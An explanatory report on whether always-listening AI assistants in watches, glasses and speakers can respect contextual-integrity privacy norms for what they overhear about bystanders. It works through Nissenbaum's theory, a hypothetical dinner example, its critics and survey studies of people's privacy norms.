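# Can an always-present assistant honor contextual norms for the information it witnesses?

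## What does an always-present assistant witness, and what is a contextual norm?

An always-present assistant is an AI assistant whose microphone, camera or screen access stays on for much of the day, not only when someone calls on it. At the end of 2026, such assistants run on watches, glasses, pins, household speakers, meeting recorders and ordinary computers. Technology firms hope that one of the wearable devices will be the next big computing platform after the smartphone. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) describes these firms trying glasses, pins, pendants and voice recorders that clip magnetically to a phone, partly to overcome public unease about privacy.

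In this report, the user is the person who owns, wears or has switched on the assistant. A bystander is anyone else it sees or hears, including the user's friends. The developer is the company that makes and runs the assistant, along with its staff and contractors. A third party is any other person or organization that may receive information.

| Kind | What it captures | When |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Nearby speech, which it turns into text and short summaries | Through the day, or in hours and places that the wearer chooses |
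| Glasses | What the wearer faces and hears; on some models also eye movement, head motion and bodily signals | On command, or without a break in modes that give running help |
| Pin or pendant | Nearby speech, and on some models pictures | For as long as it is on, or when the wearer taps it |
| Speaker | Speech in one room of a home | A detector for the wake word runs all the time; recording starts at that word, or at a sound that resembles it |
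| Meeting recorder | Every voice on a call or around a table | From the start of the meeting to the end |
| Screen-reading assistant | Whatever is on display, including other people's messages and documents | At intervals while the computer is in use, or on request |

(The last row has nothing to do with the screen readers that speak text aloud for blind people.)

The watch is the newest of these. Apple's Siri Recap takes notes on conversations through the day and summarizes them, according to Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, and it reached software developers in a test version in November 2026. One recap pictured in Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026) is titled "Personal Training Routine" and sets out a three-day workout. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*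 that people nearby get no cue that the feature is on. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Watch's Siri Recap Listens All Day and Summarizes Conversations*, gives a secondhand account of a test by the news site 404 Media, in which the summaries included conversations that the wearer had never joined.

Glasses can take in more. Sensors on the face can pick up a range of signals, including visual, auditory, ocular, head-motion and physiological ones, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 papers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on the tensions between wearers and bystanders, rates the amount of AI processing at the moment of capture as low for phone cameras, because a person works them by hand, medium for headsets, and high and continuous for camera glasses. Shipments of smart glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024, then more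 than doubled year on year in each half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Gao and colleagues. Wetherspoon, one of Britain's biggest pub chains, has restricted the use of smart glasses, Reuters reports.

### Why this differs from a chatbot

Someone who types her sister's news into a chatbot may be doing wrong, but she has decided to share it and chosen the words. A listening device can receive the same news without anyone deciding to share it, because someone spoke within range, often when neither the speaker nor the wearer was thinking about the device. *The Pen* (2026), a paper on an ear-worn assistant, cites studies of camera-equipped wearables in which unclear recording boundaries undermined trust and social comfort for both wearers and bystanders.

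Much of what the assistant witnesses is also about other people. People talk about absent friends, colleagues' divorces and children's school reports, and a recorder cannot collect only the information about its wearer.

Trask, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, point out that a user may move between home, a medical appointment, a school parents' evening and a night out with friends, each with its own rules about who may learn what. People mostly keep to these rules because they forget things and can be in only one place at a time. A single assistant goes to all of these settings and can combine what it learns. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later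 another guest greets the priest warmly and mentions being the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone exposes anyone, but a person who happens to hear both can identify the murderer. An assistant that runs all evening would hear both as a matter of course.

### Secrecy, control and appropriate flow

What such a device may do with all this depends on what privacy is. Two older ideas still dominate everyday talk about it.

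On the first view, privacy is secrecy, or more broadly inaccessibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gavison's version, in which a person has perfect privacy when "completely inaccessible to others". Trask and colleagues compare the traditional view to closed curtains or a locked filing cabinet. But someone who falls into a crevasse is also inaccessible, and nobody would say she enjoys privacy. Nissenbaum's objection is more practical. If privacy means stopping the flow of information, then almost everything useful reduces it, and privacy must repeatedly be weighed against health, security and convenience. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor would be giving up privacy, which seems the wrong way to describe a medical consultation.

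The second idea is control. Alan Westin's classic 1967 definition, quoted in *Re-Reading Westin* (Austin, 2019), is that privacy is people's claim "to determine for themselves when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them. This handles the crevasse (the victim did not choose it) and the doctor (the patient did). Charles Fried argued that friendship also depends on this control, because people mark degrees of closeness by what they tell. Someone who cannot control what others know therefore cannot really have close friends as distinct from acquaintances.

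In practice, though, control has come to mean a privacy policy and a button to accept it. Nissenbaum (2025), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, objects that this leaves the decision to people who are badly placed to foresee its consequences. An always-present assistant adds a further difficulty because the wrong person consents. The user accepts the terms, but the bystander whom the information is about never sees them. Trask and colleagues similarly note that user consent carries out the will of one party at a time, whereas a society's norms cover users and non-users alike.

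A defender of control can fairly reply that this gives control to the wrong person, and that the bystander should have it. That would be an improvement, but it still goes too far in some cases. Doctors must report certain contagious diseases to public health officials whatever the patient prefers, and it is hard to believe that every such report violates the patient's privacy.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed contextual integrity as an alternative in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a law review article about surveillance in public places, where secrecy is already gone and the older ideas offer little help. Her 2010 book, quoted in Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, describes privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information" rather than secrecy or control. In 2019, she stated more exactly that a practice preserves privacy when the information flows it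 generates conform to legitimate informational norms, and violates privacy when they breach those norms.

An informational norm is a shared expectation about which flows of information are acceptable in a given setting. Some norms are laws, but many are unwritten, and people notice those mainly when somebody breaks one. Nissenbaum's examples include the anger people feel when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage, and the custom of not asking coworkers what they earn. Norms can also require disclosure. Clients expect lawyers to reveal their credentials, and the tax office requires people to reveal their income. In her account, people lose no privacy in those cases because the flows are appropriate.

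A context is a sphere of social life, such as health care, education, family or politics, with its own roles, activities and purposes. The same place can host more than one context. A hospital usually goes with the health care context, but two surgeons who discuss their holidays in a hospital corridor are talking as friends. Location data is therefore weak evidence of which norms apply, and a sensor reading that places the wearer in a restaurant reveals very little about the norms there. Nissenbaum adds that norms vary in how finely they govern behavior, from the detailed rules of a courtroom to the norms of a social occasion, which can be quite vague. Much of what a wearable assistant overhears is said on social occasions with vague norms.

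Contextual integrity is influential among academics. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis calls it a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one. But he is critical of it, and expects that courts applying it would tend to side with companies that want data.

### The five parameters

An information flow is one passing of information. Nissenbaum describes each flow with five parameters. Take a family doctor who sends a patient's blood test to a specialist in confidence:

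- the sender is whoever passes the information on (the family doctor);
- the recipient is whoever gets it (the specialist);
- the subject is the person it is about (the patient);
- the information type is what kind of fact it is (a test result);
- the transmission principle is the condition under which it passes (in confidence).

Few patients would accept the same doctor selling the same result to a marketing company, even though the sender, subject and information type have not changed. On this theory, the question "is health data sensitive?" therefore has no useful answer. The roles of the sender, recipient and subject also matter, so the same woman may properly learn something as a patient's physician that she should not learn as the patient's neighbor.

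The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, but it is important. Consent is one example, and Nissenbaum also lists notice, legal compulsion, purchase, confidence and reciprocity, where each side learns about the other. A lack of reciprocity explains much of the discomfort about cameras. People on a street used to be able to see who was looking at them, and a camera takes that away, even though its owner can say that they were always visible to passersby.

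All five parameters need values before anyone can judge a flow. In support, Nissenbaum cites two large survey studies in which people interpreted the same description differently when it left out a parameter. Whether five are enough is less settled. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has argued for a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Use matters for assistants because a developer may receive a transcript to answer the user's question or to train its next model, and the recipient is the same in both cases.

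### One dinner and four flows

Maya wears an assistant at dinner. It listens through the evening and has persistent memory, so it keeps information about people and reuses it in later sessions. Maya's sister Ana says she is pregnant and has not told her employer.

Ana is both the sender and the subject, and Maya is the recipient. The information type is health news and a fact about Ana's job. The transmission principle is the confidentiality that sisters take for granted. Nothing has happened so far that would trouble anyone at the table.

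Over the next month, the assistant passes the fact on four more times. It sends a transcript of the dinner to its developer. Maya books a family trip and has the assistant fill in a travel insurer's form, which has a question about pregnancy. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) uses form filling as its test task for a similar reason, since forms routinely raise fine questions about what to share. The assistant then plans the trip's dates and activities with an assistant belonging to the brother of Maya and Ana, and gives the pregnancy as the reason for ruling out a day of diving. Last, it includes the news in a summary of the month for Maya.

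| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the developer | Maya's assistant | The developer, with any staff or contractors who read transcripts | Ana | Her pregnancy and her silence at work, in a transcript | Under terms that Maya accepted and Ana never saw |
| To a third party's form | Maya's assistant | A travel insurer | Ana | Her pregnancy, as a "yes" to a health question | The insurer requires an answer; Maya requested the form, and nobody asked Ana |
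| To their brother's assistant | Maya's assistant | The brother's assistant, and through it perhaps the brother | Ana | Her pregnancy, as a reason against a plan | In exchange for the brother's own constraints, with no promise of confidence |
| Back to Maya | Maya's assistant | Maya | Ana | Her pregnancy, as the assistant stored it a month earlier | Automatically, in a summary that Maya switched on |

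Ana is the subject in every row but never the sender. Neither of the two older ideas of privacy distinguishes the rows well. If privacy is secrecy, either Ana gave hers up when she spoke, and all four flows are fine, or she keeps a claim against any further telling, and the flows involving the insurer and the brother's assistant look equally bad. If privacy is Ana's control over information about her, all four flows violate it because nobody asked her. This includes the summary, where Maya reads something she already knew.

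Contextual integrity at least allows four different answers. According to Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a flow that matches the norms of its setting passes, while one that breaks a norm, or that no norm covers, needs further argument. The table doesn't make clear which flows pass. The insurer may have good reason to ask, and Ana might lose her cover over a false "no". The brother may have heard the news before Maya did, or he may play football every week with Ana's boss. Even the summary is not quite safe, because a lot can happen to a pregnancy in a month and the assistant's note would still contain the news from the dinner.

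## How does contextual integrity judge a witness that no norm foresaw?

People have old and fairly clear rules about what a sister, a doctor or a waiter may repeat, but none about what a watch may repeat, so no established rule settles whether Maya's assistant did wrong. Nissenbaum's theory includes a procedure for judging new technology, and the changes she has made to it over the years matter here.

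In the 2004 article, Nissenbaum presumed in favor of existing norms, but held that this presumption can be overcome "where adequate reasons exist" (quoted in Diamantis). Her 2010 book and her 2019 essay on the "data food chain" explain how to weigh those reasons.

### The procedure

As Nissenbaum sets it out in 2019, an evaluator goes through four steps:

1. Describe the new flow, with a value for each of the five parameters.
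2. Compare it with the entrenched norm, meaning the one that people already live by in that setting.
3. If the flow departs from the norm, treat it as a presumptive violation.
4. Weigh the new practice against the old norm, looking at the interests of everyone affected, then at ethical and political values, then at the purposes of the setting.

Under the entrenched norm, Maya keeps what Ana tells her at dinner to herself. Sending the transcript to the developer adds a company as a recipient and replaces a sister's confidence with terms of service that Ana has never seen. This is a presumptive violation, as are two of Nissenbaum's own examples at this stage of the analysis, a census bureau that gives raw data to the immigration service and a priest who repeats a confession.

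The first step is to weigh who gains and who loses. Maya gets a searchable memory, the developer gets speech that could improve its product, and Ana runs some risk that the news reaches her employer. The next step is to consider values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech. Most privacy debates stop about here, and Nissenbaum thinks they leave out the most important consideration, the purpose of the setting.

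Her main illustration is medical confidentiality. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or stay away altogether. This endangers their own health and other people's, so the leak damages health care itself as well as the patient. The same argument applies to the dinner, although the purposes of family life are harder to state than those of medicine. If Ana finds out about the transcripts, she may save her news for moments when Maya isn't wearing the watch, or stop telling her things. By making the sisters more guarded with each other, the watch would do harm even if no transcript ever leaked.

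An evaluator can call for changes to a flow instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Nissenbaum suggests changes such as restricting who receives the information, requiring authorization or adding audits. An evaluator might reject the transcript as it stands but accept one that the developer's staff cannot read and that its servers delete after producing Maya's summary.

Nissenbaum changed the second step in 2019. In her 2010 book, as Diamantis describes it, the evaluator looks for a familiar setting that resembles the new one. For instance, she compared a search engine to a public library, where what people read is confidential. By 2019 she had met too many practices with no reasonable precursor. She now holds that an evaluator can map the flow and go straight to the weighing. She admits that finding the relevant entrenched norm may sometimes be impossible, but replies that her theory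 "fares no worse than other accounts of privacy" that rely on social norms.

That reply is fair, but it is a large concession, because without an entrenched norm a flow has nothing to depart from, and the verdict depends entirely on the weighing.

### When no norm mentions the assistant

Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, expressed parts of the theory in formal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). Their norms cover whom the information is about, how it is transmitted, and past and future actions, so a norm can include a condition such as "she agreed beforehand".

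Some norms permit flows and others forbid them. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* puts the resulting rule in words: a flow is appropriate if no norm explicitly forbids it and at least one norm allows it. For a flow *f*, this comes to

appropriate(*f*) = (*p*₁ or *p*₂ or … or *p*ₘ) and (*n*₁ and *n*₂ and … and *n*ₖ)

Each *p* is true if a permitting norm covers the flow, and each *n* is true if the flow does not break a particular prohibition.

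Suppose that no norm mentions assistants. The second bracket is then true, because there are no prohibitions to break and logicians count an empty list of "ands" as true. But there are also no permissions, and an empty list of "ors" counts as false. The whole expression is therefore false, which means the information flow is not allowed.

Taken literally, this would stop the assistant from noting Ana's nut allergy or calling an ambulance if it heard her fall. The severity of the problem depends on how generally the norms are stated. "Anyone may call for help in an emergency" covers any sender, including a watch, while "Sisters may tell each other family news" covers only sisters. Some of the gaps in the norms about assistants therefore come from how narrowly someone wrote them.

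Nissenbaum has not always used the strict version. In 2019 she counted flows as appropriate if they conform to the norms "or at least do not contravene" them, which permits a flow that no norm covers. Her 2025 lecture slides, *Contextual Integrity*, return to the strict version, stating as a first approximation that contextual integrity is satisfied if and only if flows conform with entrenched norms. The two versions will usually lead to the same judgment about a doctor's letter, because medicine has plenty of norms, but they can lead to opposite judgments about a watch at dinner, where there may be no norm to apply.

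Refusal seems the better default for information about bystanders. If the absence of a norm meant permission, the company that released its device before any norms had formed would have the most freedom. But blocking information can also violate privacy under contextual integrity, as *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) points out with the example of patients who cannot tell their doctors about their health. It makes sense, then, to treat refusal as provisional until the flow has been weighed, and to write down permissions for emergencies in advance.

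### A tool, a recipient or a channel

The rule needs a sender and a recipient, and it isn't obvious which of these the assistant is, or whether it is either.

The assistant could be Maya's tool, like a notebook. In that case, Ana told only Maya, and Maya is the sender of anything the assistant passes on. Developers tend to think this way. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines an assistant by its function of acting on a user's behalf, and *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity* models it as drawing on a store of "user information" to complete the user's tasks. Ana's pregnancy would be stored there as Maya's information.

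The assistant could also be a recipient itself, another listener at the table. Or it could be a channel to the developer, who would then be the real recipient. Here is the verdict on the dinner under each reading, before any weighing.

| Flow | Tool | Recipient | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana speaks at the table | Passes: she tells Maya in confidence | Fails: no norm admits this extra listener | Fails: her words go to a company without her knowledge |
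| Transcript to the developer | Fails: Maya gives a confidence to a company | Fails: a listener whom Ana never chose reports to its maker | Nothing new: the developer already had her words |
| Insurer's form | Open: Maya owes the insurer a true answer and owes Ana her confidence | Fails: no norm lets this listener answer for Ana | Fails: a company gives an insurer news from a private talk |
| Brother's assistant | Open: it depends on what these siblings tell each other | Fails: no norm covers one device confiding in another | Fails if it goes to another company; if both assistants have the same developer, the company already has the news |
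| Summary to Maya | No flow: she rereads her own notes | Open: she already knew, but no norm covers the reminder | Fails: a company tells Maya about her sister's health |

The judgment of the summary changes most, though the facts could be identical in both cases. The summary is completely innocent if the assistant is a notebook, and rather sinister if a company is writing to Maya about her sister's body.

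Unlike a notebook, the assistant can answer insurers' questions. The notebook comparison also hides the difference that recording makes. Nissenbaum argues that ten people glancing into someone's shopping cart on ten occasions are not equivalent to one party recording and storing the contents each time. The assistant keeps everything Ana said, while Maya might forget half of it by the following week.

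If the assistant is a recipient, nobody knows what kind. People know a doctor's training, function and obligations, but an assistant in a watch has no settled role at a family dinner. Calling it a secretary would help because people know what a secretary may repeat. But people talk in front of a human secretary partly because she risks her job and reputation if she gossips, and the assistant doesn't face those risks.

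The channel reading fits some existing devices well. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) worked closely with five older adults who were getting used to an Amazon Alexa speaker. By default, Alexa saves interactions to the cloud, including background noise and conversations it picks up when activated by accident. Anyone with the account password, who may be a child, a grandchild or whoever set up the device, can access them. The participants did not know who could access their data. On these facts, the speaker is a channel to the family as well as to the company.

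*The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a panel, which included Nissenbaum, on how AI agents affect information flows. A recurring worry was that the word "agent" can obscure who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data goes.

Tracing where the data goes resolves much of the puzzle. If a readable transcript reaches the developer's servers, the developer is a recipient, whatever its advertising calls the assistant. If nothing leaves the watch, it is much more plausible to treat the assistant as a tool. The remaining question is who initiates the disclosure. When Maya tells the assistant to answer the insurer's question about pregnancy, she is the sender. But when the assistant volunteers the pregnancy to her brother's assistant to settle a dispute about diving, it is hard to call her the sender, because she made no decision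 about Ana's news.

### What the assistant deduces

Suppose Ana doesn't mention a pregnancy, but she turns down the wine, asks whether the cheese is pasteurized and leaves early. The assistant stores the note "Ana is probably pregnant". Does a norm about what she said cover that note?

Nissenbaum's 2019 essay is about this kind of case. It describes a food chain in which higher-order facts are inferred from lower-order ones. In the best-known example, the American retailer Target analyzed purchases to identify pregnant customers. The usual commercial defense is that the company obtained the purchase records properly and may use whatever it infers from them. The norms for vitamins and toiletries would then govern information about pregnancy too. Many people have the opposite reaction, that norms about pregnancy should restrict what a shop does with records of vitamin purchases.

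She accepts neither as a general rule. The flow of the inferred fact has its own five parameters and must be judged separately. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then inferring it from the user's network of friends violates those norms.

The norm about Ana's pregnancy also applies to someone who deduces that she is pregnant. In many families, the woman announces a pregnancy when she is ready, and an aunt who guesses from the untouched wine knows to keep quiet until then. An assistant that makes the same guess and tells the brother's assistant breaks that norm, even though Ana never mentioned being pregnant. A developer who protected only explicit statements would not prevent this.

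Sometimes the raw data needs stricter rules too. Nissenbaum's examples are Social Security numbers, which Americans treated casually until they learned from identity fraud what a thief could do with one, and records of who called whom, which needed stricter rules after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013.

The theory is harder to apply to data that means nothing to anyone yet. She calls such data primitives, including motion readings, electrical pulses and bare coordinates. People have norms about illness but none about accelerometer output. She recalls a puzzled manufacturer of smart building controls who insisted that privacy could not be designed into a system that handled only temperature, light and motion. Yet those readings can show where people are and how many are in a room. Voices may reveal more. Cuadra and colleagues cite Turow's report that many scientists believe the sound of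 a voice can indicate a person's weight, height, age, race and possible illnesses.

Nissenbaum says she has no clear set of recommendations for this problem. A footnote mentions a project to add the "origin" of data to the theory, in case information type stops being reliable. But she wants the burden of proof to fall on whoever processes the data, which for an assistant usually means the developer.

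*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) rejects a more radical response, which is to give up on information types because AI can infer everything from everything. The paper argues that this overstates what AI can do. It describes "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complicated concept to fit data that represents it badly. Ana, for instance, may have turned down the wine because she was taking antibiotics. But a false guess can reach an insurer as easily as a true one, and some guesses will be very good, so it would be unwise to rely on AI guessing badly. The paper's stronger argument is that however much an assistant can deduce, people can still ask who receives the result and on what terms. People may also care how far into the future a deduction reaches. In a survey of 598 people that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarize, respondents found it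 less appropriate to pass on AI predictions about the distant future than conclusions about the present.

### Whose customs, and for how long?

Contextual integrity starts from custom, which gives custom an advantage it may not deserve. Nissenbaum defends this advantage by arguing that entrenched norms usually reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She expects critics to reply that practices become entrenched because powerful people like them. She hopes that weighing customs will expose the bad ones as readily as it shows the sense in the good ones.

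This defense has a gap, because in the original procedure the weighing begins only after a flow departs from a norm. Suppose custom in a household entitles a husband to know whom his wife has talked to. If his assistant tells him about her conversations, he learns only what custom already allows, so the evaluator may never ask whether the custom is fair. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, doubts for related reasons that the theory can uncover every morally relevant effect of a technology. The 2019 version closes the gap by letting an evaluator begin with interests, values and purposes, but custom then no longer settles the easy cases.

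Customs also differ between groups, and people from several groups may sit at one table. Under Barth and colleagues' rule, a single prohibition blocks a flow of information, so if everyone's norms apply, the assistant has to follow the strictest. This is safe for secrets but works less well if one guest's family considers illness unmentionable and another guest needs help with a sick parent.

It can also be unclear which setting one is in. Diamantis tests the comparison between Google and a public library by recalling that he had to hand over his driver's license to get his son a library card. If Google is like a library, he argues, it could demand identification before every search. An assistant at dinner could likewise be compared to a diary, which may keep everything, or to a guest, who must be discreet. Diamantis expects the side with the better lawyers to choose the comparison. Prégent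 (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, objects that such looseness lets an ill-intentioned person manipulate the evaluation.

Nissenbaum wrote in 2010, in a passage Diamantis quotes, that she knew no way to handle conflicts between contexts "except case-by-case". A court can work that way, but an assistant in a watch would have to make such judgments many times in an evening.

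The most important objection for always-present assistants is that the devices may change the norms. If half the guests at every dinner wear a recorder in ten years, most people will probably have stopped objecting, and being recorded may be the new custom. Diamantis describes how a firm could bring about such a change in small steps, each close enough to current practice to be accepted. He also thinks that mistakes accumulate in favor of new flows, because a firm tries again with a slightly different product when a judge wrongly blocks a flow, but people get used to a wrongly allowed one and it becomes the norm. Nissenbaum conceded in 2010 that her framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

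Her best reply is to appeal to the purposes of the setting, which probably change more slowly than habits. If people at dinner have learned to say less, dinner is serving its purpose less well, even if nobody complains about the watches. A lack of complaints also isn't good evidence of approval. Chanenson and Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about school software, in work presented at the 2026 symposium, and suggested that some students who seemed to accept the software were only complying because they had to use it. Similarly, a guest may say nothing about a friend's watch to avoid making a scene.

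At the same symposium, according to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, Noah Apthorpe proposed pairing contextual integrity with data minimization, the principle of collecting only what a stated purpose requires. An assistant doesn't need a month of dinner transcripts to set a timer, even if a firm has slowly changed what people expect. Apthorpe acknowledges that firms can game this test too, by describing their purposes too broadly.

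Someone still has to decide what a setting is for and which norms count. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) report progress on deriving legitimate norms from a context's purpose, but say that more work is needed on how to determine those purposes. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) find that studies of how people use technology mostly identify which information flows seem appropriate and rarely use the full framework to evaluate them.

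No judge is present when an assistant decides what to share. The developer wrote the instructions beforehand, and the developer's own access to the transcript is one of the disputed flows. Diamantis suggests that contextual integrity could be made less dangerous by judging flows from one party's perspective, whether the sender's, the recipient's or the subject's, though he allows that it may be the best theory available as it stands. For the dinner, the obvious choice is Ana's perspective. Taking her perspective can't be an absolute rule, because of cases like contagious disease, but it would at least make a developer find out what people in her position expect before deciding what the watch may repeat.

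## What do people say an assistant may do with what it hears?

Researchers usually use vignette surveys to study which information flows people accept. Each vignette is a short description of one flow. The researcher changes one parameter at a time, such as the recipient, and asks people to rate each version, often on a five-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". If the ratings fall when only the recipient changes, the recipient affects how acceptable people find the flow.

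A vignette for the dinner could read: "You tell your sister that you are pregnant. Her watch sends this news to the company that made the watch." People would imagine themselves as Ana, rate that flow and then rate versions like these:

| Parameter changed | New second sentence |
|---|---|
| Recipient | "Her watch sends this news to your brother's assistant." |
| Information type | "Her watch sends your opinion of the restaurant to the company that made the watch." |
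| Transmission principle | "Her watch sends this news to the company that made the watch, if you have agreed." |

An early proposal, *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), describes a system that generates such questions, asks people to answer them, turns their answers into privacy rules, enforces those rules, and then asks again.

### Recipient, information type or condition?

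*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the home. The researchers combined eight devices (one of them a voice assistant), nine types of information, eight recipients and thirteen conditions, including "no condition", to produce 7,488 information flows. They dropped the implausible ones, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, which left 3,840. Each of 1,731 American adults rated 82 of these flows, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 to +2.

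Most flows scored below zero. Only the owner's consent had a positive average for every recipient, ranging from 0.58 to 1.38. Use for advertising scored between −1.51 and −1.24, and indefinite storage scored almost as low. The condition "If its privacy policy permits it" scored below zero for all but one recipient, which is a problem for developers who rely on a privacy policy.

The device and the information type made much less difference, with averages between −0.87 and −0.23. This may be partly because each person rated only one type of information from one device but saw the recipients and conditions in lists, which make people more likely to draw distinctions.

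Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, asked 1,738 people, about half of whom used a speaker such as Amazon's Alexa, about these devices. The recipient of the information again had the most influence on their answers. The next most important factor was the type of information when the recipient was another person, and the condition on sharing it when the recipient was an organization.

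The researchers then looked for simple rules that held in at least about two-thirds of the ratings. About 38% of ratings for sharing information with other people were on the acceptable side, but this rose to 71% when the recipient was the user's partner. For neighbors, 88% were on the unacceptable side. Some information was unwelcome almost anywhere in the household or among friends: 78% of ratings were on the unacceptable side for passing on voice recordings, and 87% for bank details.

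When the recipient was an organization, people cared whether it needed the information. They were fairly willing to let a ride-hailing app have a home address so that it could send a driver, but 80% of ratings rejected sending data to apps that had no use for it. For advertising agencies, the figure was 86%. After the researchers controlled for the other factors, people were no more accepting of data going to the company that runs the assistant than to law enforcement agencies.

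These results have held up reasonably well. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) collected 33,674 ratings from 761 people in the US about smart-home data on bystanders, and found that acceptance depended most on who received the data and for what purpose. People accepted many data flows that protected someone's safety or helped to investigate a crime, but rejected product recommendations in every case. They were less accepting of data flows from smart speakers than from cameras.

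The most recent survey of chatbot users seems to contradict this. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 ChatGPT users in the US 30 vignettes each, which produced 9,000 judgments. In every vignette, somebody received the person's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features, including the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose and the topic of the conversations.

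None of those four had a detectable effect. People rated a hospital much like an insurance company, the United States much like China, and advertising much like research on the risks of AI. Only the safeguards made a detectable difference. The average rating was 37.6 on a 100-point scale of appropriateness. Collecting data without informing people scored about 4 points lower than asking for consent first. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by 2 points, and failing to anonymize the conversations lowered it by a little over 1.

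These effects are tiny compared with those of 2018, when consent and advertising were at least 1.8 points apart on a scale spanning 4 points. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to this kind of sharing no matter who receives the data. The list of recipients may also matter, because it left out those that people had accepted most readily in the earlier work: partners, friends and apps that needed the conversations to function.

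The studies also worded consent differently. Apthorpe and colleagues specified that the owner "has given consent", whereas Tran and colleagues' vignettes said only that somebody had asked for it. People may reasonably give a company little credit for asking when the answer could have been no. Simply informing people scored about as well as asking them, which fits this explanation. Someone reading thirty similar paragraphs, each with seven changing details, may also stop noticing some of the details.

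So the recipient probably matters a great deal when some recipients have a reason to know and others don't, and much less when all of them are outsiders. Maya's assistant could pass Ana's news to someone with a reason to know, such as her brother, or to an outsider, such as an insurer.

Tran and colleagues also asked directly about the access that an always-present assistant needs. On a scale where 50 is neutral, willingness to open one's email to a chatbot in return for more personal answers averaged 17. It was 21 for access to the whole device and 35 for search history. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised these only to 25, 27 and 37. The researchers added these questions after registering their plan for the study, so the results deserve a little less weight than the vignettes, but the averages are a long way below neutral. (Many of the same people discuss their health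 and money with ChatGPT, and whether such conduct cancels their stated objections is a separate matter.)

### An assistant that listens all the time

Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, played recordings of real conversations to 178 people in the US, because rating one sentence about "audio" is different from thinking about an actual conversation. The recordings lasted about two minutes and came from linguists' collections. Each participant imagined being one of the speakers, with an always-listening assistant in the room, and suggested at least three services it might offer.

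Participants thought of services such as restaurant tips, reminders, a call to the doctor and an order for a pill organizer. When asked whether the assistant could use the conversation to provide each service, they refused for 47% of the services, allowed part of the conversation for 25% and allowed all of it for 28%. That refusal rate is high, given that participants had invented the services themselves and mostly rated them useful.

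The service's usefulness and people's comfort with it predicted permission better than the sensitivity of the conversation did. The topic had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the other factors, which counts against trying to solve the problem with a list of forbidden subjects. But people were deciding what they would share in exchange for a service, which isn't quite the same as deciding what is acceptable, and nobody asked the other speaker in the recording.

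### Five people and a deck of cards

Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five older adults, aged 62 to 85, who had each lived with an Alexa device for at least five weeks. The paper appeared in 2026, but the interviews date from the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants built information flows from cards and sorted them into "appropriate" and "inappropriate". The table gives the number who found each flow appropriate, including those who were unsure or attached a condition.

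| Information sent through Alexa | To an Amazon employee or contractor | To the person's doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire that the doctor requested | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Questions the person has asked Alexa | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| A list of interests, drawn from the person's use of Alexa | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The times at which the person used Alexa | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In this table, the doctor may have the health answers but should not have the list of interests, while Amazon may have the interests but not the health answers. One woman explained that she might be on a dating site, and said, "My doctor doesn't have to know everything about me." No ranking of recipients by trust, or of information by sensitivity, would produce this pattern. Nissenbaum's theory predicts it, although five people from New York senior centers can't establish a norm.

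The interviews are perhaps more valuable as a check on the big surveys. None of the five participants connected "an Amazon employee" with people who develop or monitor Alexa; they thought of warehouse workers and delivery drivers. The interviewer noticed this and explained, before the sorting, that such an employee could be a programmer. An online questionnaire would have recorded their answers without revealing the misunderstanding. One participant objected to sending information to her doctor through Alexa because she assumed that the doctor would have to sit and listen to it, but she had no objection to sending the same information in writing.

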